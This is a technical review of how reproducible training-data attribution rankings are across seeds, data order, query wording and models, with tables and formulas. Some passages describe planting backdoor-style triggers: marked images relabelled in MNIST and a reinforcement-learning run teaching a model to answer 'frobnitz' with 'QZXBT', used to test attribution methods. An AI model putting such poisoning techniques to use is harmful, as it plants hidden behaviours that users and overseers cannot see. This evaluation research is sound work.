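For checkpoint TracIn, representer points and the two gradient heuristics, changing the initial weights altered the list of top examples more than changing the data order did. For representer points on MNIST, the overlap was 62.5% with new initial weights and 84.1% with a new data order. The ideal form of TracIn was more sensitive to data order. Its overlap was 55.3% with new initial weights and 19.0% with a new data order, which is expected because its score depends on when the network trains on each image.

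Changing the batch size had about as much effect as changing the data order. On MNIST, the checkpoint form of TracIn, representer points and the gradient heuristics kept 72% to 80% of the top tenth. On CoMNIST they kept 68% to 71%, except for Grad-Cos, which kept 43%. Leave-one-out kept 27% on MNIST and 13% on CoMNIST, slightly more than in the other tests. The ideal form of TracIn has no result here because it assumes that the network learns from one example at a time.

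Karthikeyan and Søgaard used only four seeds and gave no error bars, but a second measurement in their paper gives some idea of the uncertainty. They compared 50 pairs of single runs that differed in both initial weights and data order, as a baseline for testing scores averaged over many runs. The averaged scores were much more consistent for most methods. The single runs showed the same general pattern as before, but on MNIST the overlap for checkpoint TracIn was 62.4%, up from 55.8% when only the initial weights changed, and the overlap for Grad-Cos was 62.2%, up from 55.4%. Changing more of the training procedure should not make rankings agree better, so gaps of six or seven points in the table are probably noise. The gap between leave-one-out and representer points is far too large to be explained by noise.

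Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe all the methods as "extremely sensitive" to initial weights, data order and batch size. That is fair for leave-one-out and influence functions, and for the ideal form of TracIn when the data order changes. It is hard to defend for representer points, which kept 84% of their top tenth on MNIST when the data order changed, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard acknowledge in their conclusion that some methods are less unstable than others. But even with the best methods, changing the initial weights replaced more than a third of the top hundred images, which matters to anyone who plans to inspect those images by hand.

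The most reproducible methods did not always find the right examples. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small mark to 100 training images of zeros and relabelled them as ones, so that the network would learn to associate the mark with ones. They did the same with the letters in CoMNIST. They then checked whether the altered training images had more influence than the clean ones on test images with the mark. With scores averaged over 20 runs, every method passed this test on MNIST, but only Grad-Cos and the two forms of TracIn passed on CoMNIST. Representer points and Grad-Dot failed there despite having the most stable top lists on that dataset, while Grad-Cos passed with one of the less stable lists.

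### Other experiments with handwritten digits

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, had already trained two small MNIST networks from different initial weights. For the test image with the highest loss, they compared the estimated effects of removing the 40 most influential training images with the actual effects after retraining. The correlation between estimated and actual effects varied little across initial weights. This is compatible with the low agreement that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found, because the estimates could be about equally accurate for each network even if different images ranked highest.

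Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues tested how far a very small change in data order could move an influence score. They trained a network with one hidden layer twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of the digit one between runs. The first of these images got a high score when the network saw it early. When it came later, its score fell by about 60% with influence functions and TracIn, and by about 40% with TRAK. A fall in one score doesn't prove that the ranking changed, since other scores may have fallen too, but it makes a single score hard to interpret.

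Panda and colleagues then trained with several seeds and, for each method, calculated the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of images it selected. It was 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn and 0.736 for TRAK, compared with 0.938 for their own method, f-INE, which treats influence as a statistical test. If the sets were of equal size, the three older methods' sets overlapped by about 72%, 72% and 85%, which is less alarming than the word "inconsistent" suggests. However, the paper doesn't give the size of the sets, which is needed to calculate the similarity expected by chance. Sets that each held half of the training images would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33 by chance, while short lists would have almost none.

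For TracIn, the result is close to Karthikeyan and Søgaard's 78.6% for a new data order. For influence functions, the two experiments differ widely, at about 72% and 33%. The size of the sets, the damping, or the way each team computed the Hessian may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, the near-zero correlations in the table don't establish a fixed property of influence functions.

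Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, credit each training image with the weight changes that occur when the network trains on it. They trained LeNet-5, a digit classifier with about 60,000 weights, on MNIST with three seeds, and displayed 40 of the most responsible images for each. Some images appeared for all three seeds, and each seed also had images of its own. With tens of thousands of training images, even a few shared ones are more than chance would produce, but they give no count. They see the differences between seeds as a strength, because their method is meant to describe the training history of one particular network.

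### Distilled images

Leave-one-out effects can repeat well in other conditions. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied distilled images, which are synthetic training images optimised so that a very small set can stand in for a large one. Their sets had 100 images, ten for each CIFAR-10 class. A small convolutional network trained on one of these sets reached 58% accuracy on real photographs.

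With so few images, Yang and colleagues could retrain the network without each one in turn and directly measure the effect of removing it. They repeated the procedure with another seed and found the two sets of effects highly correlated. They published a density plot of the Pearson correlations, but no average or top-k overlap.

Removing an image has a larger effect here than in the MNIST experiment. Each distilled image is a tenth of the training data for its class, while each MNIST image is one of 500, and the other 499 zeros or ones can easily make up for its removal. Distillation also puts as much useful information as possible into each image. The removal effects are therefore large enough to stand out from the variation between runs. This suggests that leave-one-out agreement depends on how much a single example matters to the network, and that the low agreement in the table is not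 inherent in the measure.

Agreement also depends on what is compared. Karthikeyan and Søgaard ranked the training images for a fixed test image, whereas Yang and colleagues compared a fixed distilled image's effects across the test images. Removing a distilled car should mainly raise the loss on cars, whatever the seed, and the ten test images most influenced by each distilled image all belonged to that image's class. This pattern alone would produce a substantial correlation, without guaranteeing that two runs choose the same distilled car as the most influential for a given photograph.

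Yang and colleagues also checked whether the effects depended on the rest of the distilled set. They added each distilled image to 100 real photographs and measured the change in loss. The effects measured this way had a moderately high correlation with the original ones, so the original effects came at least partly from the images themselves.

### Evidence from larger image datasets

Training sets of 800 or 1,000 images, two classes and a simple network are far from ordinary practice, and a larger task could raise or lower agreement. More training data makes each example more replaceable, which should lower agreement. But harder tasks also contain rare or ambiguous images whose correct classification may depend on one or two similar training examples, and those examples' effects could be large enough to repeat across runs. The top tenth is also a generous cut-off, because overlap tends to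 fall as lists get shorter. Two runs that share 56% of their top tenth may share only about four of their top ten images out of a thousand.

Apparently nobody has repeated the full comparison of all seven methods with a modern network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang (2020) provide the closest counterpart in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, but for averaged effects rather than single runs. They trained 2,000 copies of ResNet50, a widely used image network, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100. They measured a training image's influence on a test image as the difference in accuracy on the test image between networks trained with and without the training image. They kept pairs with the same label and a difference of at least 15 percentage points, if the network had also memorised the training image to some degree.

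Feldman and Zhang then repeated everything with another 2,000 networks. One set of networks gave 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other. Two random selections of this size from the roughly 1.8 million eligible pairs would share fewer than one pair on average. However, Feldman and Zhang chose the cut-off of 15 points partly because the two sets agreed well there. With a cut-off near 10 points, agreement was clearly lower, even though the estimates still differed by less than 1.5 points on average. Many pairs lay close to that cut-off, so small errors moved them across it.

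Such strong effects are also uncommon. In the main analysis, which used 4,000 networks, only 888 of the 10,000 test images belonged to any selected pair, and 774 of those had just one influential training image. When the difference was above 40 points, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A ranking method will still produce a top ten for the other test images, about 90% of the total, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that list to repeat, since no training image reached the threshold for them.

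The evidence for single runs at this scale is more indirect. Panda and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and used influence rankings from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to find them. Over three runs, the share of wrong labels recovered had a variance of 0.02 for influence functions and TracIn, and 0.03 for TRAK. If these figures are literally variances, the standard deviations are about 14 and 17 percentage points, which would be large. But two runs can recover the same share of wrong labels with quite different rankings, so the figures don't measure agreement between rankings.

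In their membership-inference experiments on CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues ranked images by privacy risk. They found that scores varied most between runs for the top 1% to 2% of images, and much less beyond the top 5% to 10%. They also tracked the top-ranked image from each of the twelve runs across the other runs, and found that even these images did not have extreme scores every time.

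## Agreement measured in language models and other larger models

Few direct measurements of top-k overlap between seeds exist for large models. Each one requires training the model at least twice and running attribution separately on each run, which takes a lot of computing power for a language model. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluated influence functions on GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), used a single seed because of limited computing power and lists this as a limitation.

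Apart from Panda and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the evidence comes from studies that varied something other than the seed, or varied the seed without comparing individual examples. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), for instance, compares models of different sizes. When the researchers changed the mixture of training data, the test losses of a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model mostly rose and fell together. This result measures agreement about whole datasets rather than individual examples.

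A new seed doesn't always mean a new training run. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces single components of a language model back to training examples, a new seed may change only the random test sequences or the Hessian sample.

### Synthetic tasks for a tabular model

*From Behavior to Provenance* reports high rank correlations for a tabular foundation model. Such a model learns from thousands of small prediction problems in table form and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The researchers generated a fixed set of 5,000 artificial classification tasks and trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on them. They ranked the tasks by influence on the model's average performance across 22 real datasets and compared the rankings across what they call "seed and checkpoint variants".

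The table's first column of figures gives the average rank correlation between variants for single tasks, and the second gives it for scores pooled by the mechanism that generated the task. The last column shows how much more performance fell when the researchers removed the top tenth of tasks and retrained than when they removed a random tenth. Performance is measured by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

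| Method | Single tasks | Pooled by mechanism | Removal effect beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.82 for single tasks and 0.86 for pooled scores, which match none of these rows.

The paper doesn't report how many variants there were, or how many pairs came from separate training runs. Two late checkpoints of one run share their initial weights and most of their training history, so their rankings should agree better than those of two seeds. If half the pairs came from the same run and had an average correlation of 0.95, the other half would need to average only 0.75 to give the overall 0.85 for influence functions. The table may therefore overstate agreement between seeds.

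Other features of the experiment favour stable rankings. It ranks whole tasks, averaging each task's gradient over its data, and the target is average performance on 22 datasets rather than a single prediction. Training sampled tasks 120,000 times, so the model saw each one about 24 times, which should reduce the effect of data order.

The paper doesn't report top-k overlap. If the scores followed normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.85 would mean that two variants shared about 58% of their top 5%, or 145 of 250 tasks. TRAK's correlation of 0.78 would mean an overlap of about 49%.

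**Pooling by mechanism.** The generator records how it made each task, for example whether it added missing values, a hidden common cause or a shortcut (a feature that predicts the answer only by a spurious correlation). Two runs might rely on different but interchangeable tasks, so the researchers tested whether scores for mechanisms were more reproducible than scores for tasks. If $n_c$ of the $n$ tasks have mechanism $c$, its pooled score is

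$$p_c=\frac{n}{n_c}\sum_{j\in c}\frac{I_j}{\sum_i |I_i|}.$$

This is the average score of the tasks with that mechanism, on a scale that makes runs comparable.

Pooling raised the correlation for every method, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. Averaging over many tasks reduces noise, but it also removes real differences between tasks. If neither the shared values nor the noise depended on the mechanism, averaging would shrink both variances by the same factor and leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation rises only if the mechanism explains more of the shared values than of the noise.

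The small gain is consistent with the paper's finding that influence scores were only slightly better than chance at telling tasks with a relevant mechanism from the rest (ROC-AUC between 0.55 and 0.62). A correlation over a short list of mechanisms is also less precise than one over 5,000 tasks, and the paper gives no error bars for either.

Removing the 250 tasks ranked highest by influence functions and retraining lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing 250 random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random sets, and removing the bottom 250 raised it by 0.003. Removing the top 500 had no larger effect than removing the top 250. It lowered the average by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for 500 random tasks.

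The researchers ran a narrower test on tasks with shortcuts and measured how the model handles shortcuts. Removing the highest-ranked of these tasks lowered performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for random tasks of the same kind. The ranking therefore contained information about individual tasks beyond the mechanism they shared.

The other methods did much worse in the main removal test. TracIn and TRAK produced fairly stable rankings, but their gaps of 0.002 and 0.001 were smaller than the ordinary variation between random sets. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal features instead of gradients, had a stability of 0.70, yet removing its top 500 tasks slightly improved performance.

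### Text domains across seeds in Pythia

The evidence on seeds is better for language models, but it covers types of text instead of individual examples. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With the original runs, there are ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run.

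Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used some of these runs to study influence on training as a whole. They define an example's influence as how far its update moves the weights towards those at the end of the same run. Let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_{c'}$ be the weights at two consecutive checkpoints, $\theta^*$ the final weights, and $\Delta_j$ the update that example $z_j$ would produce at $\theta_c$. The score is approximately

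$$I(z_j)\approx 2\Delta_j^{\top}(\theta^*-\theta_c)-\Delta_j^{\top}(\theta_{c'}-\theta_c).$$

The first term is large when the example's update points towards the final weights. The second is a penalty that grows when that update points in the same direction as updates from the rest of the data. The formula uses no test example, but each seed has its own $\theta^*$, so two runs measure progress towards different end points. Even within one run, the choice of end checkpoint can change the ranking.

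For each interval between checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues sampled 100 text sequences from each of 26 domains, such as finance or science. They ranked these 2,600 sequences and recorded which domains the top 5% and bottom 5% came from. They compared three seeds of a model with 160 million parameters and three of a model with 410 million, where each seed had different initial weights and a different data order. At the smaller size, they also compared three runs that differed only in initial weights and three that differed only in data order.

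The domain patterns largely persisted across seeds. In the 410-million-parameter models, science and technology texts were common at the bottom of the ranking early in training and less common later. In the smaller models, their share at the bottom tended to grow. The exception was seed 3 at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified this run as an outlier with sudden jumps in its loss and poor final performance. Only one other run of the 50, also at 410 million parameters, was an outlier by their criteria.

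Changing only the initial weights barely altered the domain patterns, while changing the data order altered them somewhat more, mainly at the bottom of the ranking in one run. The evidence is a set of plotted curves from three runs of each kind, smoothed over ten intervals, with no numerical measure of agreement. By contrast, Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that for most gradient methods on small image classifiers, new initial weights changed the top of the list more than a new data order did.

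The difference may partly reflect how Pythia prepares its data. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. A new data seed therefore changes both the contents and the order of the sequences. When Nishida and colleagues compared data orders, they were also comparing different samples of text.

The study by Nishida and colleagues can't show whether individual examples keep their ranks. Most of its comparisons involve sequences with no exact counterpart in the other run. Runs that differ only in initial weights do use the same sequences, but the study reports only domain shares for them.

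Two runs can produce top-ranked lists with the same domain shares but very different examples. Suppose a sample contains 100 science sequences and each run places 20 of them in the top 5%, so science has the same share of both lists. If each set of 20 were a random draw from the 100, the two lists would have only four science sequences in common on average.

A ranking of influential examples for "the model's answer" may also explain a different output in each run, because models trained with different seeds will often choose different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between such models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the tasks they highlight, kappa settled at about 0.5.

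### The same examples ranked by different models

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared lists of individual examples across models rather than seeds. They fine-tuned four pretrained language models with about one to seven billion parameters (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on the same 64,000 instructions and responses in the same order. For each model, they used influence functions to rank these examples by their effect on its tendency to decline questions without a reliable answer, averaged over 300 such questions.

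Every pair of models differs in size, and every pair except OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B also differs in family. Luo and colleagues compared the top 1,600 and bottom 1,600 examples in each ranking. Each group is 2.5% of the training set, so the overlap expected by chance is also 2.5%. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom examples, which correspond to Jaccard similarities of about 26% and 33%.

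These overlaps are 17 to 20 times the chance level. If the scores were normally distributed, the overlaps would correspond to correlations of about 0.78 and 0.84. More than half of each list still differed between models.

The result indirectly indicates how well two seeds might agree. Independent noise in each model's scores would lower the overlap between the models, so two seeds of one model would probably agree at least as well. But both models saw the examples in the same order, which a new seed would normally change. If a particular order affects both models in a similar way, the measured agreement includes that effect.

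Shared subject matter may also account for much of the overlap. Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. If 4,000 of the 64,000 examples were of this kind and each model's top 1,600 were drawn from them at random, the lists would overlap by about 40%, even though they had only the subject in common. Ruling this out would require checking whether the models rank examples on the same subject in a similar order, because a comparison with the lists for an unrelated behaviour wouldn't be enough.

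Comparing only the top lists can also hide agreement. The bottom list for Gemma3-4B shared 15.2% of its examples with the top list for OLMo2-1B, 12.5% with Qwen3.5-2B's and 14.0% with OLMo2-7B's, which is five to six times the chance level. Some examples apparently had large scores in several models but with opposite signs, which would mean they encouraged a behaviour in one model and discouraged it in another.

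Partial agreement between models' rankings was enough for one model's ranking to help choose which examples to edit for the others. Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in selected examples with refusals or compliant answers, then retrained the models. Examples chosen by the OLMo2-1B ranking generally changed the behaviour of the other three models more than random examples did. Luo and colleagues also tried deleting examples or doubling their weight, the interventions whose effects influence functions are supposed to predict. They chose these examples using each model's own ranking, but the effects were inconsistent and showed no reliable advantage over random selection.

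### Reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it generates during training, so each seed produces its own training examples. Because the seeds don't share a fixed list of examples to rank, top-k overlap between them has no direct meaning. Researchers can still ask whether an attribution method succeeds or fails consistently across seeds.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving extra reward to some responses that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal trained the model with three seeds under otherwise identical settings.

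The main test measured how often, among responses to the same prompt, a score ranked a response with the planted word above one without it. Chance is 0.5. One score was how closely the direction of the response's gradient matched a target gradient for the planted word. The other was the size of the response's gradient, which served as a control because it uses no target. Both results are adjusted for fluency, meaning the probability the model itself assigned to the response. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

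| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Size alone beat chance with seed 0, direction alone did with seed 1, and both did with seed 2, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reached any of three conclusions about which signal works.

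Differences in the generated responses, as well as in training, could also have caused the results to differ. The logs didn't contain the original responses, so Nautiyal generated new ones from a saved checkpoint. With a second set of responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 and its confidence interval included 0.5, which changed the verdict.

Ordinary sampling could have produced that reversal if the second estimate was about as precise as the first, because the two would then differ by less than two standard errors. The verdict changed because only one estimate passed the threshold for significance. For gradient size, new responses narrowed the gap between seeds 0 and 1 from 0.20 to 0.09. Nautiyal notes that two sets per checkpoint are too few to separate sampling noise from differences between training runs.

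The strength of the planted habit also varied across seeds. At the end of training, the model gave the planted word in response to all 20 test prompts with seed 0, but only 8 with seed 1 and 14 with seed 2.

In a coarser test, Nautiyal gave every response in a training step the same gradient and ranked all the responses. Precision was similar across the three seeds, at 0.404, 0.383 and 0.421 for gradient direction and 0.422, 0.396 and 0.385 for gradient size, compared with about 0.09 by chance. But both scores mainly identified steps in which the model was learning, and the extra rewards had helped to create those steps. Within the early period that contained the rewards, no method did clearly better than chance. The agreement between seeds therefore didn't mean that the method had found the responses responsible for the habit.

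The similarities also depended on the choice of target. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word in real responses with two possible targets. The target taken from real responses gave positive similarities for all three seeds, from 0.114 to 0.295, while the one that placed the same word artificially at the start of a reply gave −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

### Changes in the wording of the query

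Changing the query can alter a ranking even if the model and training data stay the same. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) measured this in data selection, where a ranking determines which examples to use for fine-tuning. They ranked about 330,000 candidates by how well each one's gradient matched those of validation examples for a target task, then selected the top 5%, or about 16,500.

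They repeated the selection with five wordings of the same validation examples. For mathematics problems, for instance, one version introduced the solution with "Answer:" and another with "Solution:", and the instruction also changed slightly. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the selected sets over all ten pairs of wordings. Random selection would give about 2.6%. LESS is a gradient-based selection method related to TracIn.

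| Target task | LESS, LLaMA-2-7B | TracIn, LLaMA-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | TracIn, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA (reading questions) | 41.4% | 36.8% | 62.8% | 37.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.9% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.1% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 22.6% | 28.2% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
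| Average | 48.2% | 49.1% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The averages correspond to overlaps of roughly 53% to 66%, so rewording the query replaced between a third and a half of the selected examples. In the worst case, LESS with Qwen3-4B on mathematics, it replaced about three quarters. These changes are as large as many of the differences between seeds in small image classifiers, but the methods, models and list lengths differ too much for a direct comparison.

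Some rewordings left out content. One version of the BBH queries replaced the specific task instruction with a general request to answer, and one MMLU version omitted the subject. Some change in the ranking would be reasonable in those cases. But missing content doesn't explain the lowest figures, because every mathematics version kept the complete problem and every HellaSwag version the complete passage.

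Gu and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to wording by adding a measure of similarity in meaning and by using gradients from only one middle layer, chosen because its gradients changed little between wordings. Average Jaccard similarity rose to 58.3% for LLaMA-2-7B and 48.7% for Qwen3-4B, but the wording still had a considerable effect.

An experiment on seeds can easily confuse this effect with training noise. Extend the model of signal and noise with a term for the wording $w$:

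$$I_{j,r,w}=s_j+e_{j,r}+q_{j,w}.$$

Suppose the three terms are independent, with variances of 4 for the shared values, 1 for the training run and 3 for the wording. Two runs that use the same wording have an expected correlation of $(4+3)/8$, or 0.88. If the wording also changes, the correlation falls to $4/8$, or 0.50, and someone who overlooked the change would blame the seed for all of the disagreement. Two wordings applied to the same run give $(4+1)/8$, or 0.63, which is lower than 0.88 because the wording adds more noise than the run in this example.

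Wording the question the same way for every run isolates the effect of the seed, but the level of agreement may differ with other wordings. Researchers can measure the effects of both seed and wording by scoring every run with every wording. This requires no additional training, and for methods such as LESS and TracIn, they can reuse the training examples' gradients, which account for most of the computation in attribution.

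## Why the order changes, and when the change is an error

A new seed can change the ranking even when the query wording stays the same. Some changes come from errors in measuring influence, while others reflect real differences between the trained models, in which case both rankings can be correct.

### Close scores and different weights

The simplest reason the ranking changes is that some scores are nearly tied, so a little noise can reverse their order. Adding similar data makes near-ties more common, because doubling the number of scores in the same range halves the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

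Much of the noise comes from the weights at which a method computes its gradients. Take a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of $z_j$, and $f$ is the log-odds of that label, then

$$\nabla L(z_j;\theta)=-(1-p_j)\,\nabla f(z_j;\theta).$$

Suppose $p_j$ is 0.99 in one run and 0.90 in another. Both networks classify the example correctly, but the factor $1-p_j$ rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the example's Grad-Dot score would be ten times larger in the second run if nothing else changed. Grad-Cos cancels this factor by dividing by the gradient's length, but its top lists were no more stable than Grad-Dot's in the tests by Karthikeyan and Søgaard. This suggests that the directions of the gradients also change between runs.

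Rankings also change as the weights change within a single run. Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and computed each sequence's influence at the exact step where the model used it. They compared these scores with estimates from the last saved checkpoint, up to 1,000 steps earlier. The rank correlation rose from 0.59 for the interval starting at step 1,000 to 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. The two sets of scores differ in more than the weights, because the estimates also replace each batch's update with the change over the whole interval. But we would expect this pattern if rankings follow the weights, which change quickly at first and slowly later.

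### Credit for examples seen early

The order of the data matters most for the ideal form of TracIn, which scores an example by the drop in test loss at the step where the network trains on it. Suppose A and B are near-identical photographs of an antelope, and C shows an antelope in different surroundings. The network trains on one photograph at a time, and its loss on a test photograph starts at 1.00. The losses in the table are invented.

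| Order | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | A: 1.00 to 0.60, credit 0.40 | C: 0.60 to 0.40, credit 0.20 | B: 0.40 to 0.30, credit 0.10 |
| B, C, A | B: 1.00 to 0.60, credit 0.40 | C: 0.60 to 0.40, credit 0.20 | A: 0.40 to 0.30, credit 0.10 |

If training examples A and B are near-duplicates, the network learns most of what both contain from whichever comes first, and the other adds little. With a third example, C, the ranking is A, C, B in the run where A comes first and B, C, A in the run where B does. The rank correlation is −1, although both runs end with the same loss. The checkpoint form of TracIn would give A and B nearly equal scores in both runs.

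Leave-one-out retraining gives a third ranking. If the network can reach a loss of 0.40 with C and either twin, removing A or B alone raises the final loss by only 0.10. Removing C raises it by 0.20, so C ranks first. Yet removing both twins raises it by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this masking with two neighbouring points that together determine a decision boundary, which barely moves when one is removed but changes completely when both are.

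Interchangeable examples can switch ranks between runs. Removing only one of them has a small effect, so noise easily determines which ranks higher, even if every run depends on the pair. When one replaces the other in the top k, top-k overlap counts the swap as a full disagreement. Treating near-duplicates as one example would show whether two runs rely on the same kind of image.

A different measure of influence reverses the advantage of coming early. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask how the final loss would change if a run skipped an example at one step and otherwise continued with the same batches. For an example used at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the effect is approximately

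$$I_{\mathrm{TS}}(z_j,z)\approx\eta_s\,\nabla L(z;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(\mathbf{1}-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla L(z_j;\theta_s),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$ and the product runs from the latest step back to the earliest. Each later step shrinks or stretches the change that the example made to the weights. In a direction where $\eta_k H_k$ acts as multiplication by 0.01, a hundred later steps leave $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the change. Similar examples tend to produce high curvature in the same directions, so an early example loses influence when many like it follow.

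TracIn leaves out this product. As Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, it adds up the training steps as if changing one would not alter later steps.

An example's position in the training order can affect its influence even when it has no near-duplicate. Wang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of its usual text and measured the average influence of each batch on the final model. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. A new data order moves examples between these periods. This matters most when the model sees each example only once, as is common in language-model pretraining.

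### Initial weights compared with data order

This dependence on timing explains why, in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests, a new data order changed ideal TracIn's top lists more than new initial weights did. If only the initial weights change, the same images come early in training and still tend to get the largest credits. A new order puts different images early, so the largest credits tend to go to them instead.

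Most of the other methods were more sensitive to initial weights. They use the final weights, or checkpoints saved after each full pass through the data, when the network has trained on every image equally often. When the network saw a particular image therefore matters less than the weights the run ends with.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple case to show why the final weights depend on the initial ones. If the loss is quadratic and many settings of the weights are equally good, gradient descent ends at the best-fitting setting closest to where it started, so different initial weights lead to a different solution. If a linear model can fit every example exactly, changing the data order doesn't change the final weights, provided the steps are small enough. Deep networks are more complicated, and data order does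 affect their final weights, but the same tendency may explain the results for most methods.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that initial weights caused more noise than batch composition in small image classifiers. The balance may differ for language models, because fine-tuning usually starts from the same pretrained weights, which leaves data order as one of the main sources of variation.

### Damping, solvers and random projections

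Influence functions amplify small differences between runs because they divide by the curvature of the loss. Split the gradients of $z_j$ and $z$ into components $a_i$ and $b_i$ along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions in which it acts as simple multiplication by an eigenvalue $h_i$. The score becomes

$$I_{\mathrm{IF}}(z_j,z)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{a_i b_i}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

Directions with $h_i$ close to $-\lambda$ get very large weights. With damping $\lambda=0.001$, an eigenvalue of −0.0005 multiplies $a_i b_i$ by 2,000, and an eigenvalue of −0.0015 multiplies it by −2,000. A small change in curvature between runs can therefore reverse the sign of a large contribution. This may be one reason for the near-zero rank correlations of influence functions on MNIST.

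Negative eigenvalues cause problems in practice. Schioppa and colleagues report that damping in their ResNet experiments was around 0.0001, while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. The conjugate gradient method, a common way to avoid inverting the Hessian directly, assumes there are no negative eigenvalues, and in their tests it produced scores with no predictive power. They used a related method that doesn't need this assumption. Other remedies are to keep only the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, or to use the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

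More damping should make rankings steadier, but it also changes what they measure. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all directions get nearly the same weight and the ranking approaches the Grad-Dot ranking.

Random projections, which TRAK uses to reduce the dimension of gradients, add a different kind of noise. For two unrelated gradients of length one, projecting to $k$ dimensions with a standard random matrix gives their dot product an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions. Two training examples whose true dot products with the test gradient are 0.050 and 0.045 could easily swap places when the software draws a new matrix, even without retraining. Reusing the same matrix makes the ranking repeatable for a given model, but no more accurate.

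### Larger models and larger datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested how noise in the leave-one-out effect varies with model size. They trained each model with ten seeds, kept the last five checkpoints from each run, and repeated this with each training image left out. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average removal effect differed from zero. They report the p-value averaged over all pairs. A higher value means more noise relative to signal.

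On 150 MNIST images from three classes, the mean p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network, 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer was pretrained and was then fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. It had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network (roughly 600,000), so parameter count doesn't explain the difference in their mean p-values.

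The third layer's effect is much smaller than it looks from these figures. The main text presents all three results as tests of batch composition, but the appendix lists the three-layer run as a test of initial weights. In that test, the value rises only from 0.331 with two layers to 0.370 with three. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison shows no increase (0.692 and 0.687). The jump to the transformer is large on MNIST, but the transformer differs in architecture and pretraining as well as complexity.

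The p-values are also more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If removal had no effect and the test were well calibrated, they would average 0.5, but they average 0.786. One likely reason is that the test counts all variation between seeds as noise, although much of it may cancel when a full model is compared with a reduced model that shares its seed. A removal effect that is hard to detect across seeds can therefore still be measurable within a single seed.

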